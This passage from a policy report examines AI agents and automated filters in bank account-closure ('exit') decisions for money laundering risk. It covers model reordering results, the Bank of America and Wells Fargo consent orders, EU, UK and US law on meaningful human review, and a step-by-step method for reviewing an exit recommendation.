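Reordering helped the weaker queues and harmed the stronger ones, although the losses on AMLNet were small and statistically uncertain. On the stronger AMLWorld queue, the same networks ranked suspicious transfers better than the original model did but made the list of accounts worse, because each account a network moves up takes another account's place. Multi-GNN brought in about 31 positive accounts that were connected to others in the queue, but it pushed out about 36 that the original model had already found.

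The harm also depended on how many accounts the bank could review. On AMLWorld, the average loss grew to about 35 positive accounts with a queue of 2,167 accounts. The networks outperformed the original order only at 3,916, when investigators would be reviewing most of the 6,057 candidates. Hong and colleagues recommend that a bank test any reordering on its own past cases, at the number of reviews it plans to carry out, and keep the original order if that works better.

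The experiment did not involve exits, and a "positive" account might belong to someone who unknowingly received laundered money. The experiment is still relevant to reading a case file. A convincing diagram of suspicious transfers is evidence about the transfers, but it does not establish that every account in the diagram deserved investigation, let alone that the bank should close them all.

### What AI agents do with the file

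Investigators traditionally build the case file themselves. They compare the alert with the customer's profile and earlier payments, search for news, look at connected accounts and write up what they think happened. An AI agent can do much of this gathering and drafting, which is attractive because there are so many cases. The AMLP Forum, an anti-money-laundering industry group, cited an FCA figure of 238,396 suspected money mule accounts closed in 2025, or about 650 a day.

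FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that AI agents halve the time it needs to research fraud, sanctions and money laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Because the bank is describing its own work, this is better evidence than a sales pitch, but it covers only the speed of the research, not its accuracy, whether an agent goes on to recommend an exit, or who signs the decision.

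American Banker's *The backlog that never shrinks* (2026), a webinar sponsored by the software company Alloy, promotes AI agents as a way to clear backlogs and cut the cost of each investigation without hiring more staff. These are an advertiser's claims, and a shorter backlog could come from better research or from less careful decisions.

The time an agent saves can improve human review or weaken it. An investigator who spends 40 minutes researching each case and 20 minutes deciding it completes eight cases in an eight-hour day. If an agent halves the research time, the investigator could spend 40 minutes on each decision, or still spend 20 and complete 12 cases a day. A bank that wants to handle more alerts with the same staff will choose the second option. Investigators also learn about the customer while doing the research, so the same 20 minutes may lead to a less informed decision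 when somebody else, or an agent, has gathered the records.

Yang and colleagues found that their model became less accurate and more expensive when it had to read long records and do the arithmetic itself, so they used code for the arithmetic. An agent that calculates a customer's total cash deposits by reading through statements is likely to get some totals wrong. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. To do that, an investigator needs access to the underlying records as well as the agent's draft.

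### From the file to an exit recommendation

Some banks use a rule to decide when to recommend an exit. The best-known is the "three strikes" policy, which the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal described as common. The bank's system counts the suspicious activity reports (SARs) filed on a customer and, at a set number, refers the case for exit or starts the closure. Such a rule costs little to run, applies consistently, and stops a bank from reporting the same customer for years without deciding what to do.

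The weakness of counting suspicious activity reports (SARs) is that several may concern the same pattern. If a bank reviews an account again a few months after filing a SAR and finds similar payments, it may file a second and then a third without having learned anything new.

Small businesses that handle cash are especially exposed to account closure. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some criminals split their deposits to stay below that amount. A café that deposits $9,000 in cash every week can look as if it is doing the same. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports*, an analysis of US guidance from October 2025, repeated suspicious activity reports about such deposits often created an expectation that the bank would end the relationship, which may have led banks to drop legitimate restaurants, convenience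 stores and hair stylists.

The guidance, from the Treasury's financial crime unit FinCEN and the banking regulators, removed some of the pressure to file SARs. Banks do not have to file one for deposits near the reporting limit unless there are other signs that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rule. They also have no general duty to separately review, after each SAR, whether the activity has continued. With fewer automatic reports, customers should reach a bank's limit on SARs less often, unless the bank keeps filing as it did before.

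Examiners expect US banks to have criteria for handling repeated SARs, including whether and when to close an account, but no number of SARs obliges a bank to close one. Similarly, in the UK, the Home Office's *004/2021* (2021), a circular on SAR confidentiality, states that submitting a SAR should not oblige a bank to end the relationship. It also notes that SARs can name people who have no link to crime.

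The circular advises banks to avoid mentioning SARs in their internal papers about an exit where possible. The papers should instead give the basis for the decision, such as commercial factors, a breach of the account's terms, the bank's risk appetite or its inability to complete customer due diligence. This advice is hard to follow when a rule recommends exits by counting SARs, because a reason such as "the customer has three SARs" is what the paper should leave out. The bank can solve this by describing the payments that caused concern and explaining why it cannot manage the risk. If it writes only "outside risk appetite", it hides the rule from the reviewer.

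Where no fixed rule applies, an investigator or an agent has to judge the case, and regulators' language encourages them to act. When a customer's activity does not match what the bank knows about them, the bank must take "prompt action" to manage the money laundering risk, according to the FCA's *Santander UK plc* (2022). This could be a phone call, a request for invoices or a limit on certain payments, but an exit is the most final option and the easiest to show an examiner.

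An exit can also come at the wrong time for the police. The AMLP Forum describes a case in which a firm suspected a customer of opening several accounts with false identity documents. The firm asked the National Crime Agency for a defence so it could end the relationship and pay out the remaining money. The agency's intelligence unit refused because the customer was already under investigation. A good exit recommendation therefore has to consider what will happen to the money.

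### How a recommendation goes wrong

Old information can make ordinary behaviour look suspicious. The profile in JevRisk contains what customers declared when they opened their accounts. Yang and colleagues point out that large cash deposits may fit a restaurant owner but not a student, and a student may later open a restaurant. If the bank has not updated the profile, even an accurate model will produce a wrong result, and a new agent working from the same profile will repeat the error. Asking the customer is often the quickest way to correct it.

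Mistaken identity is harder to notice once it enters the file. An investigator who accepts a false name match may add a news article about somebody else, and an agent may then summarise the article as part of the customer's history. The summary can be wrong about the customer even if it reports the article accurately. A later reader who sees the same allegation in the alert, the summary and the recommendation may mistake it for three separate pieces of evidence.

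Language models also sometimes invent facts, such as a business connection that appears in no record. A reviewer can catch these by checking each statement against its source. One-sided selection is harder to catch because every statement may be true. An agent that has to explain why an account raised an alert will tend to collect facts that fit the alert, and may leave out a regular salary, the customer's earlier explanation or the red flags that the account did not trigger. Yang and colleagues kept those absent red flags in the file so that their model also received the results of checks that had found nothing. A bank could require exit recommendations to include these results too.

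Some errors come from proxies. A bank cannot observe criminal intent, so it relies on facts it can observe, such as a customer's nationality, type of business or transfers to a particular country. These facts may have some predictive value. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of an Italian factoring firm, a company that buys unpaid invoices, in which the number of incoming connections, weighted for geographic factors, was associated with higher risk. The researchers had labels for only 288 clients, showing whether each had a connection to a money laundering trial.

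Even a sound association describes a group and is weak evidence about a particular member. It may also reinforce itself. If a bank investigates customers with links to one country more often, it will find more to report among them, and a model trained on those reports will rate the next such customer as riskier.

Charities can trigger several proxies at once. One pattern of concern that Nahimana and Gaba list is many small transfers into a single business account, and a successful appeal for donations produces the same pattern. If the charity then sends the money to a disaster zone abroad, the account also shows large international transfers. To distinguish the charity from a laundering operation, an investigator has to know what it does, which they cannot learn from the payment data alone.

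### Unequal effects on Muslim customers and migrants

Name screening can treat groups unequally even if every investigator is fair. Arabic names have many accepted spellings in the Latin alphabet, and some are very common, so a search that allows for variants can return more false matches for people with these names. Suppose a system produces 200 false matches per 10,000 customers in one community and 50 in another, and investigators wrongly recommend an exit in one false match out of 50. That results in four wrongful exit recommendations per 10,000 customers in the first community and one in the second. A check on the investigators' work alone would miss this difference because their error rate is the same for both groups.

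Establishing whether this happens at UK banks, and on what scale, would take data. The concerns that representatives of Muslim communities raised with the FCA identify a plausible problem but do not measure it. The 2012 closures of Somali-American money transfer companies' accounts show how a whole community can lose a service because of a shared link to one country, but a single episode cannot show how often this happens. A proper test would compare closures among customers with similar accounts and different backgrounds, and would count false alerts as well as exits. Many firms would struggle to supply these figures, given the gaps the FCA found in firms' records.

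For migrants, part of the effect comes directly from the law. UK banks must check their account holders against a government list of "disqualified persons", people whom immigration law bars from having an account, and report any match to the Home Office. The Home Office's *Money laundering reporting obligations in relation to the reintroduction of banking measures* notes that a bank may also consider itself required to submit a SAR about the same person. An immigration match could then count towards an exit for financial crime, even though the bank has seen no suspicious payment. If the match is wrong, the bank may still count the SAR after the immigration error is corrected.

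### The fraud filters at Bank of America and Wells Fargo

Two US cases from 2022 show what can happen when a bank relies on an automated filter. Both concern freezes for suspected fraud, and neither involved an AI agent, but the weaknesses in review would matter just as much in an exit.

Bank of America had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards. When cardholders reported payments they had not authorised, staff could compare the payment's location with where the person lived, look at cash machine footage or contact the person. Such claims surged in the summer of 2020. According to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank, from 28 September 2020 the bank ran the claims through a filter with three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and generally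 froze the account.

In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would require a detailed review of individual accounts, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume. It then used the filter alone to decide roughly 188,000 claims from affected customers. In California it also applied the filter to more than 11,000 older claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

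Customers went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. In California the bank generally told them to prove their identity again through the state's employment agency, which answered and resolved only 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. Until March 2021 the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the media, so most customers had no practical way to get a person at the bank to look at their case.

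The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, and paid the CFPB a $100 million penalty. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed another $125 million penalty (OCC, 2022). The CFPB estimated in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* that customers would receive hundreds of millions of dollars in redress. Hill (2026) reported in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the OCC has since ended its order.

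The CFPB's order prohibited the bank from freezing these card accounts "solely" because of an automated filter. The bank might be able to comply by having an employee quickly sign off on each freeze. The order's second requirement is therefore more important. It requires the bank to reasonably consider all relevant information, including its own records, when it investigates a claim.

From at least 2011 until October 2016, an automated system at Wells Fargo identified accounts with suspect deposits "for employee review", according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank. If the bank then believed a deposit was fraudulent, largely because of the system's result, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. Customers could not access any of their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it. The freezes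 affected more than a million people, and the bank was providing over $160 million to compensate them.

In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" for the freezes and did not mention the employees, but its order suggests the failure went beyond the filter. Even a correct suspicion about one cheque did not justify blocking a customer's wages, and the bank could have held only the suspect deposit. The order required the bank to use such narrower measures when they were reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. An employee who checked only whether the filter had found a suspicious deposit would have missed this problem, because the harm came from the bank's standard response to suspicious deposits.

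Under the CFPB's order *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), Wells Fargo paid a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion in redress, but those sums also covered car loans, mortgages and fees. Wells Fargo (2025) announced that the order ended in January 2025.

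## What the law requires of the human decision

The orders against Bank of America and Wells Fargo bound only those two banks. Other closures fall under general law, which differs between the EU, the UK and the US. From July 2027, EU law will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses software or AI to end a relationship on money laundering grounds. UK law usually lets a bank close an account without human involvement, as long as the customer can then ask for a person to review the decision. US federal law gives the customer no general right to human review, before or after the closure.

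### The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624) is the only provision in the three systems written for this situation. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, banks in every member state must apply it from 10 July 2027, with no need for national legislation. It allows banks to make decisions through automated processes, including profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person), and through "processes involving AI systems". The word "involving" is broad enough to cover a case where an AI agent drafts the case file and an employee approves the closure, so the bank must still meet three conditions.

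Point (a) allows the system to use only data that the bank obtained under Chapter III of the Regulation, which covers customer due diligence, including transaction monitoring. An AI agent that also searches the customer's marketing profile or past complaints would probably break this limit.

Point (b) requires human intervention in any decision to enter into a relationship with a customer, or to refuse to enter into or maintain one, so it covers exits. It also applies when the bank increases or reduces its due diligence on a customer. A risk score that automatically moves someone into enhanced due diligence therefore needs human intervention too, perhaps long before anyone proposes an exit. Point (b) does not list freezing an existing account.

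The Regulation does not define "meaningful human intervention", but gives its purpose as ensuring that the decision is accurate and appropriate. An employee who confirms that a café owner did deposit €9,000 in cash every week has checked accuracy. To check appropriateness, the employee must separately judge whether closing the account is a suitable response to those deposits, and consider alternatives such as asking for the café's till records.

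The wording of point (b) makes it difficult for a bank to argue that it can close the account first and offer human intervention to customers who complain. The point covers "any decision" of the listed kinds and does not depend on a request from the customer, and a person cannot easily ensure the accuracy of a decision that the bank has already carried out.

Under point (c), the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and may challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion to the authorities. The Regulation does not specify who hears the challenge, and the scope of the exception is open to some doubt. A narrow reading fits better, because the text attaches the exception to the report and not to other decisions based on the same facts. On this reading, customers cannot demand an explanation of the report or contest the bank's choice to send it, but they can still challenge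 the closure. A bank might prefer a broader reading in which any closure connected with a report falls outside point (c), but that would remove the right from many of the customers who most need it. Under the narrow reading, the bank would still have to explain the closure without revealing that a report exists.

Point (c) refers to "the customer", so a company should be able to use it, whereas data protection law protects only individuals.

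The Regulation also requires a bank that processes data about criminal convictions and offences to have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. An agent's summary for the reviewer that turns a newspaper's allegation into "linked to fraud" would not meet this requirement. Banks that share information in official partnerships may pass on AI-generated material only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight. A bank must also keep its due diligence documents, and its assessment of whether to report a suspicion, for five years after the relationship ends. A supervisor or court can use these records to check the decision against the evidence.

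Article 76(5) probably does not apply when a bank closes an account for purely commercial reasons, because the Article concerns data that banks process to prevent money laundering. This gives banks a reason to label closures "commercial". But Article 76(4) prohibits banks from processing data for commercial purposes on the basis of the Regulation, so a bank that searched its due diligence files for unprofitable customers would risk breaching that paragraph.

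### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Until July 2027, the main EU protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing an account ends a contract and so has a legal effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

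Whether the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies depends largely on whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar idea to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

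The Court of Justice of the EU widened the protection on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

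The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have to ask for an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to give one.

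### When staff nearly always accept the recommendation

Suppose an EU bank's AI agent recommends 1,000 account closures in a year and staff accept 990 of them. The bank could argue that the SCHUFA ruling is irrelevant because that case involved two companies, whereas here the bank both produces the recommendation and makes the decision. On this argument, the customer can hold the bank responsible for both, so there is no gap in legal protection.

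That is a reasonable point, but it does not take the bank outside Article 22. The question remains whether the 990 decisions were based solely on automated processing. The SCHUFA ruling is still useful on that question because the Court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, not at who formally decided, so an employee's signature is not enough to take a decision outside the article.

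The 99% acceptance rate does not by itself prove that the agent made the decisions, because careful reviewers will also accept nearly all of its recommendations if they are usually right. The Court set no percentage above which a score becomes a decision. The answer depends on how staff reviewed the 990 cases in which they accepted the recommendation. If they opened the payment records, considered the customer's explanations and sometimes asked for more evidence before agreeing, they made the decisions themselves. If they spent two minutes on each file and rejected only the ten with obvious mistakes, such as the wrong customer's name, the agent in effect decided the rest. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which is hard for a bank with a very high acceptance rate and no record of its reviewers' work.

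*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* cites the Spanish data protection authority's view that any assessment of human intervention must consider the overseers' qualifications and diligence. Even an experienced investigator who is free to disagree may add nothing if the bank's files give no reason to doubt the agent, and a junior employee may spot a mistake but be unable to stop the closure.

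The SCHUFA ruling applies more directly where another company supplies the score. If a fraud-scoring firm rates customers automatically and banks close almost every account it rates as high risk, the firm may itself be making automated decisions about those customers and may owe them an explanation.

A bank whose human review is only a formality needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception fits poorly because closing an account ends the contract instead of performing it. Once the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies, such a bank cannot rely on Article 76(5) as a law authorising the automated decision, because that article itself requires meaningful human intervention in account closures.

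### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice described a proper explanation on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. She relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

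The Court held that a company must explain, concisely and in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every calculation would not be enough. Telling the person how much different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A bank that used a score like JevRisk's could tell a customer that the score was 0.48 and would have been 0.12 with a lower-risk occupation. If the bank had recorded the wrong occupation, the customer could then show the error.

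Banks may worry that such explanations would teach criminals how to avoid detection. In a related situation, the Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. But the ruling did not concern suspicion reports, and Article 23 of the GDPR allows national laws to restrict these rights where necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect crime.

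Customers have a right to this explanation only if the decision was automated within the meaning of Article 22. If staff really weighed the case, customers can still ask for their personal data but cannot use the ruling to demand an explanation of the reasoning. Article 76(5)(c) will give them a right to an explanation of money laundering decisions even where a human has intervened meaningfully. The Court has not yet said how detailed an explanation under that provision must be, but the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is the obvious starting point.

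### The digital omnibus and the AI Act

Article 22 has not changed so far, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities wanted the changes clarified, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

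Member states moved partly toward the critics' position. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April 2026 note for their negotiators, proposed a compromise that kept the prohibition. The Council's revised draft in May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would still loosen the contract exception by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the company should choose the least intrusive.

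The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* (7 December 2026) that divisions within the Parliament's largest group had paused its negotiations. Even if the looser contract exception becomes law, Article 76(5) will still separately require human intervention in exits.

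The EU's AI Act adds little here. Its strictest duties, including human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. The list of these systems includes AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness but excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, and it has no entry for a private bank's money laundering checks or account closures. An agent that only recommends account closures is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, though it could become so if the bank also used its output to decide who gets a loan. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a separate amending law postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

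### The UK's rules on automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new Articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings came after Brexit, so UK courts may consider them but do not have to follow them.

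Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, as an account closure does. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. A bank that closes an account mainly because of a risk score will therefore find it harder to show that human involvement was meaningful.

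Article 22B bars a bank from taking a significant decision solely by automated means if the decision relies even partly on special category data, such as information about a person's religion, ethnicity or political opinions. The only exceptions are explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. An AI agent can easily bring such data into a file, for example by noting donations to a mosque or summarising a politician's speeches. The law treats suspected crime separately from special category data, so an ordinary money laundering file does not trigger this restriction.

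Article 22B also prohibits a bank from fully automating a significant decision if its legal basis for using personal data is a "recognised legitimate interest". The 2025 Act created a list of these interests, including the prevention of crime, that organisations can rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests. A bank can avoid the restriction by relying on another basis, such as an ordinary legitimate interest, but then it has to weigh that interest against the individual's.

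Outside those restrictions, a UK bank may let software close an account on its own. Article 22C then requires the bank to tell the customer about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Banks must usually give notice of a closure, so customers often have time to use these rights before the account closes. The rights apply only to individuals, including sole traders, and not to limited companies.

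These safeguards apply only if there was no meaningful human involvement. A bank can therefore avoid providing them by saying that a person reviewed the case, and a customer who never sees the file will struggle to disprove this. This gives banks an incentive to describe a quick sign-off as a real review. The EU's Article 76(5) avoids this problem by giving the customer the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision, as well as to human intervention.

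The main dispute in the UK is therefore over what "meaningful" means. The law firm Keystone Law, advising employers, says that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. That excludes an employee who looks at the file only after the customer complains. It does not by itself exclude an employee who can stop the closure but never reads the evidence, though the word "meaningful" would be pointless if that person's involvement counted. Article 22D allows the government to make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for them.

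The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) covers the scope of Article 22A, the restrictions and the safeguards. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) reported evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The consultation closed on 29 May (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*). According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, final guidance was expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The draft shows how the ICO is likely to interpret the law, but courts would decide what the Articles mean.

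### Crime prevention exemptions in the UK

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has an exemption for personal data that an organisation uses to prevent or detect crime. It applies only to the extent that respecting a right would be likely to harm that purpose, so a bank has to consider each case and cannot exempt its whole financial crime department. The exemption can suspend the customer's rights to see, correct or erase data, but it does not cover the rights relating to automated decisions.

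A bank that has closed an account automatically therefore cannot use this exemption to refuse human intervention, but it may be able to withhold the evidence the customer would need to argue their case. The offence of tipping off further limits what the bank can say. These limits make the human reviewer even more important, because the reviewer can read the whole file and may be the only person able to notice that a suspicious payment has an innocent explanation. The UK's money laundering regulations have no equivalent of Article 76(5), so they do not separately require a person to make the decision to close an account.

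### The United States

US federal law gives customers no general right to have a person review a bank's decision to close their account, and it has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. The account agreement normally allows the bank to end the relationship. The 2025 executive order on debanking instructed federal agencies but did not create such a right.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people a right to reasons when a lender turns them down, but that right does not cover the closure of a checking account (the American term for a current account). The Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to notify applicants of an "adverse action" and to give the specific reasons or tell them how to obtain them. The rules can also apply when a lender ends an existing credit account. But credit means a right to defer payment, and a customer with money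 in a checking account has lent money to the bank, so closing the account is not an adverse action under this law. If the bank also cancels the customer's credit card, it may have to give reasons for that decision but not for closing the checking account, even if both decisions came from the same alert.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank that acts against a consumer because of information in a consumer report must name the company that supplied the report and tell the consumer about the rights to get a free copy and dispute its accuracy. This often applies when a bank refuses to open an account because a specialist agency has reported problems with the consumer's account at another bank. It can also apply when a bank uses such a report to review an existing account.

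A typical account closure for financial crime risk falls outside these rules because the bank relies on its own records of the customer's payments, which are not a consumer report. Even when the bank must send a notice, it does not have to explain why it considered the information serious enough to close the account. The customer can ask the reporting agency to correct a mistake, but the bank does not have to reconsider its decision.

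California has gone further than federal law. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions cover decisions about providing deposit and checking accounts, and businesses must comply from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person understands the system's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European idea of a meaningful review. However, this definition of human review, the clearest in American law, will rarely protect someone whose bank account is closed, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy statute. That exemption includes most of the data a bank holds about its retail customers.

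### The three systems compared

| System | Human decision required? | Explanation owed | Right to contest | Main exceptions and limits | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | Yes, meaningful human intervention in exits that come from automated or AI processes | Yes, if the customer asks | Yes, but the Regulation does not say who hears the challenge | Suspicion reports; probably purely commercial exits | In force since July 2024; applies from 10 July 2027 |
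| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent justifies full automation | Meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision | Yes under the contract and consent exceptions; an authorising law must provide its own safeguards | National restrictions to prevent crime; companies have no rights | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Usually no; full automation is restricted for special category data and barred where the bank relies on a recognised legitimate interest | Information about a solely automated decision | Yes for a solely automated decision, including human intervention | Tipping off; crime exemption for access to data; companies have no rights | 5 February 2026 |
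| US: federal law | No | None under these laws for a deposit account closed on the bank's own records; a limited notice if it used a consumer report | No general right; consumers can dispute errors in a consumer report | Suspicious activity reports are confidential | No general rule on human review in force |

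## How to review an exit recommendation

The laws on automated decisions leave the method of review almost entirely to the bank, but financial regulators have come closer to describing one. In its 2024 review, the FCA said a bank should close an account only on reasonable and properly considered grounds. It expects the bank to act in proportion to the risk it has identified, train the staff who make the decision, and record their reasons.

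The European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets common standards for banks and their supervisors across the EU, asks for more. Its *Guidelines on policies and controls* (2023) require a bank to have "considered and rejected all possible mitigating measures that could reasonably be applied" before it ends a relationship. EU banks have had to make every effort to comply since November 2023, according to *EBA Guidelines on effective management of ML/TF risks* (2023), a notice from the Finnish supervisor, FIN-FSA. The guidelines do not bind UK banks, and the FCA accepts any reasonable concern about financial crime as proper grounds for closure. A UK reviewer who works through every alternative is therefore following good practice more than a rule.

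Both regulators work within global anti-money-laundering standards written by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. FATF (2014) called for "case-by-case, not wholesale" decisions about customers. According to the Council of Europe's *De-risking*, FATF standards require a bank to end a relationship only where it cannot mitigate the risk. In February 2025, FATF added the word "proportionate" to its standards (FATF, 2025). A proportionate measure matches the level of identified risk and effectively mitigates it. Closing an account over an expired passport is disproportionate because it is too severe for the risk. A payment limit that a money mule can easily avoid is also disproportionate, because it does not effectively mitigate the risk.

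None of these texts sets out a step-by-step procedure, but together they imply one.

### Start with the source records

The reviewer should open the bank's records before relying on the agent's summary. The name, date of birth and address on the identity documents should match the person in the alert. The payments should appear on the statements with the amounts, dates and recipients that the recommendation gives. The reviewer should disregard any claim in the recommendation that they cannot trace to a record.

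The date of each record matters too. According to Finance Magnates' *Two-Thirds of FCA's AML Fines Trace Back to Outdated Customer Records*, 45% of the fines under review involved outdated or incomplete data. Ghana International Bank failed for five years to notice that a business client had stopped trading. Old records hid risk in those cases, but they can also make a customer look riskier than they are.

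The reviewer also needs to look for what the summary omits, such as an explanation the customer gave last year or an earlier review that cleared the same payments.

### State the risk in a sentence

A usable statement of the reason for closing an account names the conduct the bank suspects and the evidence for it: "On 3 March the customer received £8,400 from four people who later reported a fraud, and sent it on within an hour." That is specific enough for somebody to check and for the customer to answer, whereas "activity consistent with money laundering" describes thousands of accounts. If the reviewer cannot write a specific statement, the bank does not yet have a reason to close the account. The FCA says that policies allowing rejection on grounds that seem "spurious, speculative or unfairly biased" are unlikely to satisfy the Consumer Duty.

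Writing the sentence sometimes shows that crime is not the real concern. If the reviewer believes the bank could manage the risk but does not want to pay to do so, the file should give cost as the reason. The recorded reason also affects the national figures, because the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) counts only exits in which financial crime was "the principal driver".

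### Look for an innocent explanation

The reviewer should ask what lawful activity would produce the same payments, and which record would distinguish it from the suspected crime. The EBA expects banks to establish in advance the likely nature, amount, source and destination of a customer's transactions. If a bank never did this, it is guessing at what is normal for that customer.

Asking the customer is often the quickest way to find out. A specific question, such as "What were the three payments from J. Smith in May for?", will get a better answer than a request for "source of funds information", especially if the bank says which documents it will accept. The question should not mention an alert or a report. If even a neutral question might warn a suspect, the reviewer should consult the nominated officer before asking. This is the person at the bank who receives staff's suspicions and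 decides what to report to the authorities.

A customer's failure to reply is weak evidence against them, because the letter may have gone to an old address. The bank should try a second channel before it treats the customer as uncooperative. A reply also needs checking, because fraudsters coach money mules in what to say. The reviewer should test it against something the customer does not control, such as the sender's payment reference or a company's public accounts.

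### Separate the customer from the category

The EBA tells banks to distinguish the risk of a category of customers from the risk of an individual in it. A reviewer can do this by removing the customer's nationality, trade and links to particular countries from the statement of risk. If the remaining facts would not justify closing the account of someone in a low-risk category, such as a dentist, the recommendation is based on the customer's category and not on the customer's own risk.

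Facts about a customer's category can still help a bank decide how much to ask and when. A bank may reasonably ask a money transfer business more questions than it asks a dentist, and ask them sooner, but it should decide the case on the answers. A reviewer sees one file at a time, so someone else has to compare outcomes between groups.

### Consider measures short of an exit

The EBA's guidelines require a bank's written policy to list the alternatives to exit it will consider, including closer monitoring and, where national law permits, restrictions on particular products or services. For especially vulnerable customers, such as refugees, the guidelines also list possible limits on turnover, transfers, deposits and payments from people the bank has not verified. Larger payments can still go through if the customer explains them.

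| Concern in the file | Narrower measure | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cash of unclear origin | A cap on deposits, with sales records for anything above it | The records prove false |
| Transfers to a higher-risk country | A limit on amounts, or approval of each transfer | The customer sends the money through someone else |
| Payments from strangers | A block on senders the bank has not verified | The customer needs the public's payments, as a charity does |
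| Missing identity documents | Alternative documents and a clear deadline | The bank still cannot complete its legal checks |
| Misuse of one product | Removal of that product | The same conduct continues through another |

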